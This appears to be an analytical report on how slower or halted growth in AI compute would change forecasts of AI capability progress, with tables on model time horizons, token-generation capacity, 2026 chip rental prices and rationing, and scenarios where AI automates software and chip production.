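Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending plans as of September 2025, as reported by The Information. They assumed that each dollar would keep buying more compute at the historical rate, and that growth after 2030 would continue at its 2029–30 pace. In this forecast, OpenAI's compute stays near its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. As a result, AI reaches 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% reliability seven years later than it otherwise would.

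The delay is longer at 80% because the 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, so it has further to go when compute growth slows. Each doubling still to come takes longer than it would have done:

delay = doublings remaining × (new doubling time − old doubling time)

A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours needs 3.4 doublings to reach 167 hours, which is a month of full-time work. That takes about 14 months if each doubling takes four months, or 27 months if compute growth halves at the start. If the same model's 80% horizon is an eighth as long, or two hours, it needs three more doublings to reach the target. The total time is then 26 months on trend and 51 months with half the compute growth. Halving compute growth therefore causes a delay of 13 or 14 months at 50% reliability and nearly twice that at 80%.

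The table extends the example to other rates of compute growth. It assumes a four-month doubling time when compute grows 4x a year, which was about OpenAI's rate in 2024 and 2025.

| Compute growth a year | When a company might see it | Horizon doubles every | Months to 167 hours at 50% | Months to 167 hours at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | OpenAI's recent pace | 4 months | 14 | 26 |
| 2.6x | its compute grows only as fast as the world's in 2026 | 5.8 months | 20 | 37 |
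| 2x | roughly the world's growth after 2027 in Dean's projection | 8 months | 27 | 51 |
| 1.5x | flat budgets, with chips still improving | 14 months | 46 | 87 |
| 1.15x | loss of Taiwan's chip output | 40 months | 134 | 253 |

The last two rows are probably too pessimistic about the first year or two, because the formula skips the adjustment period. If compute stops growing, the formula gives no progress at all, but under the software equation, progress fades gradually. If software efficiency starts out improving at 3.5x a year and b = 1, it would still be improving at 1.7x a year after one year and 1.3x a year after three. Over those three years it would improve almost fivefold, compared with 43-fold on the old trend.

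### Horizons sped up but compute didn't

Recent data provide one test of the rule that horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. Time horizons doubled every seven months in the data that Whitfill and colleagues used, but have doubled about every four months since 2024. If the rule holds, compute growth must have risen from about 3.5x a year to about 9x.

Compute growth did not speed up in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* shows that the company's computing capacity roughly tripled in each of those years, reaching 1.9 GW in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year over the same period, after allowing for more efficient chips. Anthropic's compute grew faster in 2025, but by less than 6x on Epoch's estimate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for leading language models has grown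 5x a year since 2020, with no faster trend for recent years. Growth in the capacity of new chips has slowed since 2023.

If training compute grows 5x a year and γ is 0.454, as estimated, time horizons could double every four months only if software efficiency improved about 20x a year. Published estimates of that improvement run from 3x to 10x. The old seven-month doubling time would require 2.7x, which fits the other evidence well. Either γ has risen or something outside the model is now lengthening time horizons.

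Reinforcement learning is the main suspected cause of the faster trend in AI progress. *METR Time Horizons*, the forum post that expected the fast trend to end in 2026 or 2027, calculates that after two years of doubling every three and a half months, models' time horizons were about ten times longer than the old trend would have made them. That equals two extra years of progress at the old rate, though spending on compute grew no faster, and the post concludes that capabilities depend less on compute than people had believed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the best fit to the data is a jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by a trend two to three times as steep. But developers began using more reinforcement learning and more inference compute within the same few months, so Epoch can't tell which caused the change.

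The effect of halving compute growth depends on what caused the extra speed. If the extra speed comes from a source that doesn't need growing compute and won't run out, halving compute growth slows only the older part of the trend, and the horizon doubles every 5.6 months. It then grows from 16 to 167 hours in 19 months, instead of the 27 it would take if progress slowed in proportion to compute growth. If the extra speed came from a one-off expansion of reinforcement learning that is now ending, doublings will take seven months even without a chip shortage. Halving compute growth would lengthen them to 14 months, and growing from 16 to 167 hours would take almost four years.

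### The forecast with newer plans

OpenAI's plans have grown since Whitfill and colleagues made their forecast. Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that the company said in a memo it was planning 30 GW by 2030. OpenAI had identified more than 8 GW of that, and a source told Kim that the company could see where another 14 GW would come from.

Going from 1.9 to 30 GW in five years means growing 1.74x a year. With chips becoming 1.26x more energy-efficient each year, OpenAI's compute would grow about 2.2x a year, a little over half of its recent growth rate in compounding terms. Most of the slowdown would come late. If OpenAI has 12 GW at the end of 2027, which is one reading of its "low double-digit" forecast, its compute grows about 3.2x a year until then and 1.7x a year afterwards.

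The next table applies the proportional rule to this path. It starts in spring 2026 with time horizons of 16 hours at 50% success and two hours at 80%. The two-hour figure is again an assumption. The two right-hand columns assume different doubling times for horizons if compute kept growing 4x a year.

| Months to reach 167 hours | Four-month doublings | Seven-month doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 50% reliability, compute on trend | 14 | 24 |
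| 50% reliability, OpenAI's plans | 16 | 38 |
| 80% reliability, compute on trend | 26 | 45 |
| 80% reliability, OpenAI's plans | 43 | 93 |

If the fast trend lasts, the planned slowdown hardly delays AI that can do month-long tasks at 50% reliability, because it arrives in 2027, before compute growth falls sharply. At 80% reliability, the delay is about a year and a half. If the old trend returns, the delay is a little over one year at 50% reliability and four years at 80%. The original forecast had delays of four and seven years, so the newer plans remove much of the delay even on the slower trend. OpenAI still has to find the money for these plans.

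### Adding researchers to the model

Whitfill and colleagues treat experiments as the only input to software research. They acknowledge that this assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, since extra researchers, human or AI, make no difference in their model.

An appendix to the paper adds human researchers and gives them about two-thirds of the weight in research. Halving compute growth then slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The result barely changes because OpenAI's staff grows only 1.6x a year, much more slowly than its compute. AI labour could grow far faster. If research labour grew tenfold a year and compute 3.5x, halving compute growth would slow the growth of time horizons by only about 26% under the same formula. That calculation assumes that labour can replace experiments fairly easily, the point on which Davidson and Epoch AI disagree.

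Some evidence suggests that labour already matters. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, METR attributed roughly 80% of the recent speedup at Anthropic to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. The estimate is a rough guess about one company, but it is hard to reconcile with a model in which only compute matters.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, accounts for both AI labour and slowing compute growth. In Kwa's model, AI can do a fraction f of the tasks in AI research, and people concentrate on the rest, so their effective labour is multiplied by 1/(1 − f). At 50% automation each researcher does the work of two, and at 99% the work of a hundred. Compute grows 2.6x a year until 2029, then 2x a year in 2030, and the growth rate declines steadily to 1.25x a year by 2058.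 AI still automates 99% of the research around 2032 in the median simulation.

A rough calculation shows why the slowdown causes so little delay. With values from the middle of Kwa's ranges, going from 37.5% automation at the start of 2026 to 99% requires about a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. At the starting rates of 2.6x a year for hardware and 5x for software, that would take 5.7 years, until late 2031. By the time compute growth slows, more than half of the increase has happened, on a logarithmic scale, and automation is speeding up research.

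Kwa's result is therefore weak evidence about the effects of a severe or early slowdown. He expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless someone deliberately slows AI or progress "hits a wall". In his example of a wall, growth in compute and human labour slows around 2030, nobody makes an architectural breakthrough, and companies find nothing new to spend resources on. A chip shortage would cause only the slowdown in compute growth.

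In Kwa's model, the date depends most on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much more capability each further step of automation takes. He chose the ranges for both mainly from other forecasts and by asking around. The relative weight of labour and compute matters less because both grow quickly, but it would matter more if compute stopped growing.

### If compute stops growing

The AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the group behind AI 2027, can simulate a complete stop in compute growth. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all of an AI company's coding. With earlier settings chosen by Daniel Kokotajlo, the model predicted this milestone in 2030. If experiment and training compute stopped growing at the start of 2027, the date moved to 2039, so the remaining three years of progress took twelve. If they stopped growing at the start of 2029, the date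 moved only to March 2031.

The fourfold slowdown in the first case combines the end of compute growth with slower software progress. About half of AI progress comes from growth in training compute, and that half stops at once. The other half comes from software. In the model, experiment compute accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort, so effort grows only 30% as fast as before. Software progress slows gradually towards 30% of its old rate, because researchers keep the compute they already have and miss only the additions they would have received. Over the first twelve years it averages about half the old rate, which leaves total AI progress at about a quarter of its old rate.

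Stopping compute growth in 2029 causes a shorter delay because the milestone is only about a year away by then and software progress has had little time to slow. Getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, AI far beyond the best human experts, still takes four years instead of 1.3.

A slowdown in compute growth has to start well before a milestone to delay it much. In November 2026, according to Globaia, all six people who wrote the AI Futures Project's latest forecast expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If they are right, a chip shortage that begins in 2028 would come too late to delay that milestone. Their forecast relies heavily on METR's assessment of Anthropic, and they call the analysis highly preliminary.

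### A sudden tenfold cut

Losing existing chips would slow AI progress more than getting no new ones. In simulations with a modified AI Futures Model, a company that loses 90% of its research and training compute and gets no replacement progresses about six times slower than one whose compute stays frozen at the original level (median estimate, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8). The delay relative to continued compute growth would be even longer.

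In the modified model, a company builds capability through continuous training, and each FLOP counts at the software efficiency of the day the company uses it. The usual shortcut is to multiply all the compute a company has ever used for training by its current software efficiency, but this doesn't work for a sudden compute cut. Reducing the total by 90% would make the company's best model instantly worse, even though the company still has that model. Leaving the total unchanged would apply every later software improvement to training that finished years earlier, so the cut would hardly matter.

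Immediately after the cut, the company adds capability at a tenth of the old rate. The rate then partly recovers as software improves, and eventually settles at N times slower than without the cut. At any given level of capability, the company has a tenth of the hardware but spends N times as long there, so it needs software 10/N times as good as it would otherwise have had. Improving that better software is harder by a factor of (10/N)^b. If the cut also reduces research effort by a factor of m, then

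N = m × (10/N)^b, and so N = (m × 10^b)^(1/(1 + b))

For example, if m = 2.5 and b = 1, then N is the square root of 25, or 5. The company's software has to be twice as good at each level of capability, which makes the next improvement twice as hard, and research effort is 2.5 times lower.

The AI Futures Project's interviews and surveys suggest that ten times as much experiment compute raises research effort about 2.5 times, but the effect should be larger once plentiful AI labour leaves compute as the main bottleneck. The table gives N for several values. (With research effort as the input, b is 1 divided by the r of Eth and Davidson, so b = 0.5 means r = 2.)

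| Fall in research effort (m) | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| 3.2 times | 4.6 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| 5 times | 6.3 | 7.1 | 7.9 |

Every value in the table falls within the simulated range of 3.5 to 8. Even under optimistic assumptions about software, the company is about four times slower, because it needs hardware both to find better methods and to train each better model.

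The slowdown depends little on how capable the company's AI is when the cut comes. With median settings it varies between about 5.2 and 6, and a cut two years before the Automated Coder gives about 5. The true figure could well be higher, because the model treats all training as one continuous run. In practice, a new model design sometimes requires training from scratch, which would take ten times as long with a tenth of the chips.

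### A square-root rule

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a paper on whether rival countries could keep an agreement to pause AI development, uses a simpler rule. At a given level of capability, the pace of research rises with the square root of research compute. Quadrupling compute doubles the pace, and cutting it tenfold makes progress about 3.2 (√10) times slower. Gan calls the square root an assumption and did not estimate it from data.

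His rule is the tenfold-cut formula with m = 3.2 and b = 0. Setting b to zero means that better software never makes the next improvement harder to find, so losing chips slows a company's progress only by slowing its research. At b = 1, the same fall in research effort would make progress 5.6 times slower.

Gan's model covers the period from the Automated Coder to an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. His baseline length for this period, 18 months, comes from an example by the AI Futures Project. In the baseline, compute quadruples every year, and research becomes ten times as productive over the period because better AI helps with it. He calculates that the period would last about 22 months if compute only doubled every year, 32 months if it didn't grow, and 100 months if it were cut to a tenth and then stayed flat.

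| | Compute growth halves | Compute stops growing | Tenfold cut, then no growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | progress takes 2 times as long | progress fades towards zero | not modelled |
| AI Futures Model | no result given | about 2 to 4 times as long to the Automated Coder | about 6 times as long as with frozen compute |
| Gan | about 1.25 times as long | about 1.8 times as long | about 3.2 times as long as with frozen compute |

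The models disagree even about the mildest and most likely of these changes. Halving compute growth doubles the wait in one model and lengthens it by only a quarter in another. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a company needs constant growth in compute just to offset ideas getting harder to find. In Gan's model, better AI makes research easier faster than other factors make it harder, so progress accelerates even with a fixed stock of chips. Gan models a world in which AI already does most of the research, whereas Whitfill and colleagues model one in which people do.

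For the next few years, before AI does most of the research, a delay between these two figures seems most reasonable. The strict proportional rule failed when time horizons sped up after 2024, and labour clearly contributes to progress. But Gan's assumption that ideas don't get harder to find conflicts with most historical estimates of software progress, in which research inputs had to keep growing to sustain the pace.

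OpenAI's plans won't provide a clear test of the proportional rule until 2028. If its compute growth slows from 4x to 3.2x a year in 2026 and 2027, the horizon doubling time should rise from 4 months to 4.8 under that rule, a difference far too small to detect with METR's current measurements. From 2028, growth of 1.7x a year should lengthen it to about ten months. If horizons keep doubling every four or five months after that, compute growth matters much less than Whitfill and colleagues assumed.

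## How scarce hardware changes what happens once capable AI exists

How quickly a capable AI model changes the economy depends on how many copies the world can run, so a forecast can get the year of a milestone right and still be wrong about what follows. If a company trains a model that can do an accountant's job, it must run many copies to do the work of a million accountants, and each copy occupies chips for as long as it works. Those chips come from the same factories as the chips used for training and experiments.

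### How many tokens the world can produce

Emberson and Sevilla, in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), estimated how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) the world could produce per second with the chips sold by the end of 2025. They imagined running Kimi K2.6, the most capable open model in May 2026, on all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips. These 3.4 million chips, which work in racks of 72, made up about 40% of the world's AI compute.

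A model reads a whole request at once, which keeps the processors busy, and then writes the answer one token at a time. For every token, the rack has to move all of the model's parameters, about 500 GB, from memory to the processors, along with the stored record of each user's conversation so far. So processor speed mainly limits reading, and memory speed mainly limits writing. A rack can read new requests while it writes answers to earlier ones, and each pass through the parameters serves all the users sharing the rack.

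Take requests with 8,000 tokens to read and 1,000 to write. Before corrections for real-world losses, a rack serving B users at once finishes a batch in about

max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B) milliseconds

Here 1.5B is the processor time and 869 + 0.5B is the memory time for B users. Moving the parameters a thousand times takes 869 milliseconds, regardless of the number of users. Adding users raises output until the two times are equal, at about 869 users. Beyond that, the rack generates 1,000 tokens every 1.5 milliseconds, or about 670,000 a second.

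Real racks are slower than the formula predicts. Epoch AI compared it with 111 test runs of a closely related model and found that chips reached about 65% of their peak processor speed and 30% of their peak memory speed. That lowered the estimate for a GB200 rack to about 400,000 tokens a second. The table gives the totals for all 48,000 racks. The last column shows those totals divided by 35 tokens a second, roughly the slowest speed Epoch thinks users find acceptable.

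| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens written per second | Agents at 35 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 (general use) | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 (a typical coding request) | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 (a long coding session) | 500 million | 14 million |

Long contexts use more computing resources because the computation for relating each token to all the earlier ones grows with the square of the length, and because reading the stored conversations takes more memory bandwidth. An agent that spends days on a large project belongs near the bottom of the table.

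### Agents are not workers

About 30 million people develop software for a living, and 47% of developers in one 2025 survey used AI every day. That makes about 14 million daily users. The chips in Epoch's estimate could have run one long-context agent for each of them, with no capacity left for anyone else.

The other 60% of the world's compute would raise the number to about 36 million if it ran the model equally well. If AI companies kept half of all compute for research, about 18 million agents would remain. The best closed models probably need more compute. GPT-5.5's price per token was 7.5 times Kimi K2.6's, and Epoch guesses that half of GPT-5.5's price was profit while Kimi's developer charged little more than its costs. If so, each GPT-5.5 token took about 3.75 times as much compute, and the compute for 18 million agents would run only about 5 million.

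Agents can run around the clock, so 5 million of them work as many hours as 21 million people with 40-hour weeks. A token count doesn't measure how much they get done in those hours. Kimi K2.6 was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and no number of copies of it could have replaced most workers. A later model that could do a whole job might need many more tokens per task. Eth and Davidson give the example of an early system that needs a thousand seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. At that rate, 5 million agents would do the work of 5,000 experts working around the clock, or 21,000 working 40-hour weeks.

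The price of tokens is a smaller obstacle than their supply. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. Epoch estimates that this buys about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6 or 5 million from Claude Opus 4.7, including the cost of input. An agent writing 35 tokens a second produces 126,000 an hour, which costs about $1.50 with Kimi and $7.50 with Claude. If an agent could replace a developer who costs $60 an hour, the employer could pay eight times the Claude price and break even. In a shortage, the price of tokens would probably rise until only well-paid work justified it, and people in lower-paid jobs would keep them for longer.

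AI research needs far fewer agents than the wider economy. By Epoch's figures, one H100-equivalent can run about 1.8 long-context copies of Kimi K2.6. A company that wanted 100,000 AI researchers would therefore need about 56,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If the model took 3.75 times as much computing, the share would be 12%. The company would probably have enough chips to run the researchers, though a shortage of chips for their experiments could still hold it back. AI could therefore automate much of AI research while the world still had far too little hardware to automate much else.

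### Is demand outgrowing supply?

Epoch AI expects inference capacity to grow about 3.4x a year for a fixed model and context length. Total processor speed grows at that rate and total memory speed at 4.1x, and in the long run the slower of the two limits growth in capacity. Demand seems to be growing much faster. Google's count of the tokens it processes has risen about 10x a year, and so has an estimate for all providers by Exponential View, a technology newsletter. If both trends continue, demand will roughly triple each year relative to supply.

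It is much less clear when demand would overtake supply. Exponential View put the world total at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. Google's figure very likely includes the tokens that models read. If the world total does too, and models read eight tokens for each one they write, they were writing about 570 million a second. That is 3% of the short-context capacity, and demand would take more than three years to catch up.

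Epoch's other estimate starts from heavy users. Meta's employees each used about a million written tokens a day, and an Apple engineer who spent the full allowance on Kimi K2.6 could use 25 million. If every developer who uses AI daily matched one of these rates, they would together need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. Capacity was 6 billion tokens a second at typical coding lengths. With demand growing 10x a year, it would exceed capacity within about five months starting from the upper figure, or in about three years starting from the lower one.

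Neither estimate is reliable enough to predict when a shortage would begin. The upper figure assumes that 14 million people spend, on average, the most that some Apple engineers may spend. The token totals combine short search summaries from small models with long coding sessions on large ones. Token prices also fell over the same period, so part of the tenfold growth came from customers buying more because tokens were cheaper. At constant prices, demand may have grown much more slowly.

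Figures for single models are even harder to interpret. According to CNews' *DeepSeek не хватает мощностей. Старые диалоги отключают, суточный лимит заканчивается моментально* (2026), DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed 33.6 trillion tokens on the marketplace OpenRouter in one week of October, nine times as many as the week before. Customers there can switch models in minutes, so much of the increase probably came from people who had been using competitors' models. DeepSeek still had to handle the extra load, and no company could have bought enough chips for it in time.

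### Rationing in 2026

Companies' actions in 2026 are better evidence of a shortage than these totals. In March, Anthropic began slowing access to its models at busy times, and OpenAI closed Sora, its video generator, to free computing power. In April, Anthropic's service was down for about half an hour a day, and GitHub stopped accepting new subscribers to its coding assistant, as Hindustan Times reported. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, spoke of "very tough trades" over projects the company had not pursued for lack of compute, according to FeedBagel's *AI Compute Scarcity Emerges as GPU Rental Prices Surge 48%*.

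Even Meta, which had about a million H100-equivalents for its AI laboratory at the end of 2025, could not buy all the Gemini access it wanted. Constantin (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports in *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* that Google limited Meta's use of the models because it lacked capacity, and that Meta told its staff to save tokens. In November DeepSeek introduced a daily limit, cut the maximum length of a single input to about 40,000 characters, and stopped letting users resume chats that had been idle for a week. CNews also reports that DeepSeek plans a 1 GW data centre in Inner Mongolia, no part of which will open before late 2027.

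Chip rents rose as well. A one-year contract for an H100 went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March, and chips for immediate use had sold out, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. In *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI*, the investor Tunguz (2026) put the rent of an Nvidia Blackwell chip at $4.08 an hour in April, 48% more than two months earlier. CoreWeave raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three. The longer minimum hurts small companies most because they can't commit for that long.

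Two reports of the same market data in October give different figures for the rise in chip rents since January. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives 160% for the H200 and 35% for the H100, while *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 143% and 54%. In both reports, H200 rents more than doubled, although Nvidia launched the chip in 2024 and rents normally fall as chips age. The cloud company Nebius raised its rates by another 17% to 21% on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

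GPU rents began to fall in November. The commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a SemiAnalysis note that SpaceX had cut the rent for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to $10–12, and that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. A market index showed H200 rents down 16% and B200 rents down 9% since the start of the month. Brokers also told The Information that some AI start-ups were trying to pass on servers they no longer needed (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*).

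Elon Musk replied that only clusters of fewer than about 5,000 chips were getting cheaper and that rents for large training clusters were still rising, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商* (2026). Musk sells this capacity, so he has an interest in calling it scarce, but analysts at New Street Research also see no collapse. They say in CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) that SpaceX only brought small customers' prices close to what Anthropic and Google already paid. CafeF notes that neither company has confirmed the lost lease. At SpaceX's new asking price, the 50,000 chips would bring in about $2.2 billion a year, or 6% of what Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX from December.

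After the November fall, H200s and B200s still cost about twice as much to rent as in January. More supply is coming. JPMorgan expects shipments of AI chips to rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. New American rules that stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in Southeast Asia will also free some capacity for others.

### Customers or research

A company that is short of chips has to divide them between serving customers, which pays for more chips, and research, which produces the model that will keep those customers. If the company earns an average of $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent across all its chips, and half of them serve customers, each H100-equivalent serving customers earns about $20,000. Moving 100,000 of these to research would then cost about $2 billion a year in revenue.

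In 2026 the companies seem to have protected research from the hardware shortage. Anthropic limited its customers' use while most of its compute bill went on training, research and internal use, and OpenAI gave up a product. Companies could shift even more of their hardware to research once AI can do much of the research itself, because an extra chip used there would then speed up progress more than it does now. A company might then keep its best model mostly for its own use. The public would see slow improvements and tight limits while progress inside the company was fastest.

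### Today's best capability gets cheaper

Epoch AI doesn't expect a shortage to price ordinary users out. Smaller models soon match the large models of a year earlier, so most people could switch to them, leaving the largest models to customers with valuable work. Kimi K2.6, for example, reached GPT-5's level within about eight months and sold for a fraction of GPT-5.5's price. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* compared eleven open models with eight closed ones and found that the cheapest suitable open model did a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed one. Some of that gap is profit rather than efficiency, and Ornn sells data on chip prices, but the finding is consistent with Epoch's view.

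Gains in software efficiency multiply with growth in the supply of chips. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds every year, in line with the estimate by Genewein and colleagues, and inference capacity grows 3.4x, the number of agents the world can run at that level grows about 10x a year, as fast as demand for tokens has grown. Suppose the first AI able to replace an office worker needs 100 times as much computing as Kimi K2.6. The racks in Epoch's estimate could run only 140,000 long-context copies of it. The number of copies would reach 14 million in two years if both trends held, or in about four years if software improved but the supply of chips stood still.

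Vlad Galabov, an analyst at Omdia, disputes that efficiency will relieve the shortage. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026), he argues that AI agents call a model many times for a single task, so the number of human users does not limit their demand for computing. Prices in the autumn fit his view. Parekh notes that B200 rental prices rose 48% from late August while Anthropic's token prices fell by about half, so cheaper tokens did not leave chips idle.

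Both sides can be right. Efficiency gains make any fixed level of capability plentiful within a few years, but chips stay scarce because customers use the freed computing power to run more agents or better ones. The shortage therefore matters for transformative AI mainly in the first two to four years after a capable system appears, and it matters less if that system needs little computing power from the start.

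### From better software to better chips

Capable AI could also help end the shortage by improving chips and building more of them. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect AI to automate software research first, then chip technology, and finally chip production. In each case, better AI leads to more computing power or better use of it, which leads to better AI.

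Software comes first because the work happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can collect all the data they need from their own staff. Chip technology covers research and design at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Most of this work also happens on computers, but much of the knowledge passes from one specialist to another and never reaches an AI company. Researchers also have to test many ideas in physical experiments. Chip production needs robots that can do mining, construction and maintenance, and robotics has progressed slowly.

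| What AI automates | Delay before AI benefits | Chance that the feedback accelerates by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | about 3 months to train a model, less for small refinements | about 50% |
| Chip technology | months to bring a change into the factories, then many months to make enough chips | about 65% |
| Chip production | years to build new factories | about 80% |

The last column applies the same test as for software, whether doubling the input more than doubles the output. The slower steps are more likely to pass. Historically, the computing that a dollar buys has doubled about five times for each doubling of research on computing hardware, though part of that research was equipment, which thinking alone can't replace. In production, if robots can build everything that a chip factory needs, including more robots, then twice as many robots build twice as much, and any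 improvement in robot design makes growth accelerate. Forethought estimates the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and about 90% when chip production is included. These estimates assume full automation and ignore regulation and war, so the overall chances are lower.

The delays have a large effect because a better chip design helps only chips that haven't been made yet, while better software helps every chip at once. If the trend holds, the world will have about 52 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and add 80 million in 2027. If AI designed a chip that was twice as fast for the same materials, and factories switched to it in the middle of 2027, they would add 120 million that year instead. The year-end total would be 172 million rather than 132 million, so six months after the switch, doubling chip performance would have raised total compute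 by only 30%. A software improvement that doubled efficiency would double effective compute as soon as companies installed it.

Some hardware changes take effect faster than others. TSMC can often start printing a new Nvidia design without delay, but a discovery at ASML has to be built into new machines before it can affect any chips.

### How far automation could shorten construction

C.C. Wei, the head of TSMC, says that a new factory takes two to three years to build and that "there are no shortcuts", but Forethought expects advanced AI to find ways to speed this up. It suggests that, as a theoretical limit, effective compute could double in about a day. Recently it has doubled about every three months. Part of Forethought's argument is that a population of fruit flies, and so the number of fly brains, can double in days. Forethought doesn't forecast this speed, and it admits that general-purpose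 chips may be much harder to make than fly brains.

The speed at which xAI built Colossus is a poor guide to how fast chip factories can be built, because Colossus is a data centre that used chips from existing factories. A chip factory needs clean rooms, permits and hundreds of specialised machines, and then its staff have to adjust the process until most of the chips work. AI could speed up the design and perhaps the adjustments, but it could do little about permits and would need robots or people to install the machines.

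Building factories faster would also help only once if the machines inside them remained scarce. Suppose robots cut the time to build a factory from 30 months to 10. The factories under way would open up to 20 months early, a large one-off gain. But if ASML still made about 100 extreme ultraviolet machines a year, the supply for later factories would not increase. To raise the long-run growth rate, AI has to speed up ASML, its suppliers, and the companies that make their tools. Forethought similarly distinguishes the final assembly of a factory from "the machines that make the machines", which take longer to automate.

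Its three scenarios differ mainly in whether AI can shorten these delays before software runs out of improvements:

- In the gradual scenario, neither software nor chip technology is enough for acceleration. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020–24 and speeds up over years as AI and robots expand the whole industry.
- In the bumpy scenario, software raises effective compute about a thousandfold and then slows. Chips and factories take over later, slowly at first.
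- In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months. The resulting AI shortens construction so much that hardware growth takes over before anyone notices a slowdown.

The rapid scenario requires more to go right than the other two. Software has to improve enormously without more chips, and the new AI then has to overcome physical delays that today's engineers can't. In the other two scenarios, AI far beyond human ability arrives only after a long industrial expansion. Forethought thinks strategists have given these two scenarios too little attention.

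Scarce hardware would also change who has power, because the longer AI progress depends on new hardware, the more countries have a say in it. If software alone were enough for progress, whoever owned the most chips at the start would have the advantage, most likely one or a few American companies. If progress needed better chips, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could withhold something essential. If it needed many more factories, countries that build quickly, such as China and the Gulf states, would gain influence.

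### A cap on what companies can deploy

Epoch's estimate limits how many copies of a model the world can run. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models a stricter limit, in which companies can't deploy a new level of capability at all until they have enough computing for it. His paper, from September, follows AI that helps to improve itself. Software can reach a level of capability on schedule, but the level counts as deployable only if

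compute required ≤ compute available

For illustration, Burtsev assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as AGI and that available compute grows by about 28% a year. In the scenario he uses, software takes 11.8 years to get from AGI to superintelligence. The outcome depends on headroom, which is the compute available when software reaches AGI divided by the compute AGI requires. His formulas give the following delays for headrooms of 8, 2 and 0.75.

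| Headroom | Delay to AGI | Time from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | 11.8 years |
| 2 | none | 15.6 years |
| 0.75 | 1.2 years | 18.4 years |

With a headroom of 2, for example, compute has to grow 50-fold, which takes 15.6 years at 28% a year. The chip shortage delays only the later milestone, so a forecaster who checked only the date of AGI would not notice it.

All these numbers are assumptions, and 28% is very slow growth. If compute doubled every year, as it roughly does on Dean's path after 2027, it would grow 50-fold in 5.6 years. With a headroom of 2, the world would then have enough compute for superintelligence well before the software was ready. But in Burtsev's fastest scenario, software gets from AGI to superintelligence in less than six months. Compute that doubles every year would still take 5.6 years to grow 50-fold, so the faster the software improves,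 the more of the wait is due to hardware.

That result depends on the 100-fold requirement staying fixed. Burtsev notes that better algorithms reduce the compute a given capability needs, and he treats his figure as what remains after such reductions. But a software explosion fast enough to produce superintelligence in months might also greatly reduce the compute it needs. If the requirement fell from 100 times AGI's compute to twice AGI's compute, a headroom of 2 would be enough, and companies could deploy superintelligence on the chips they already had.
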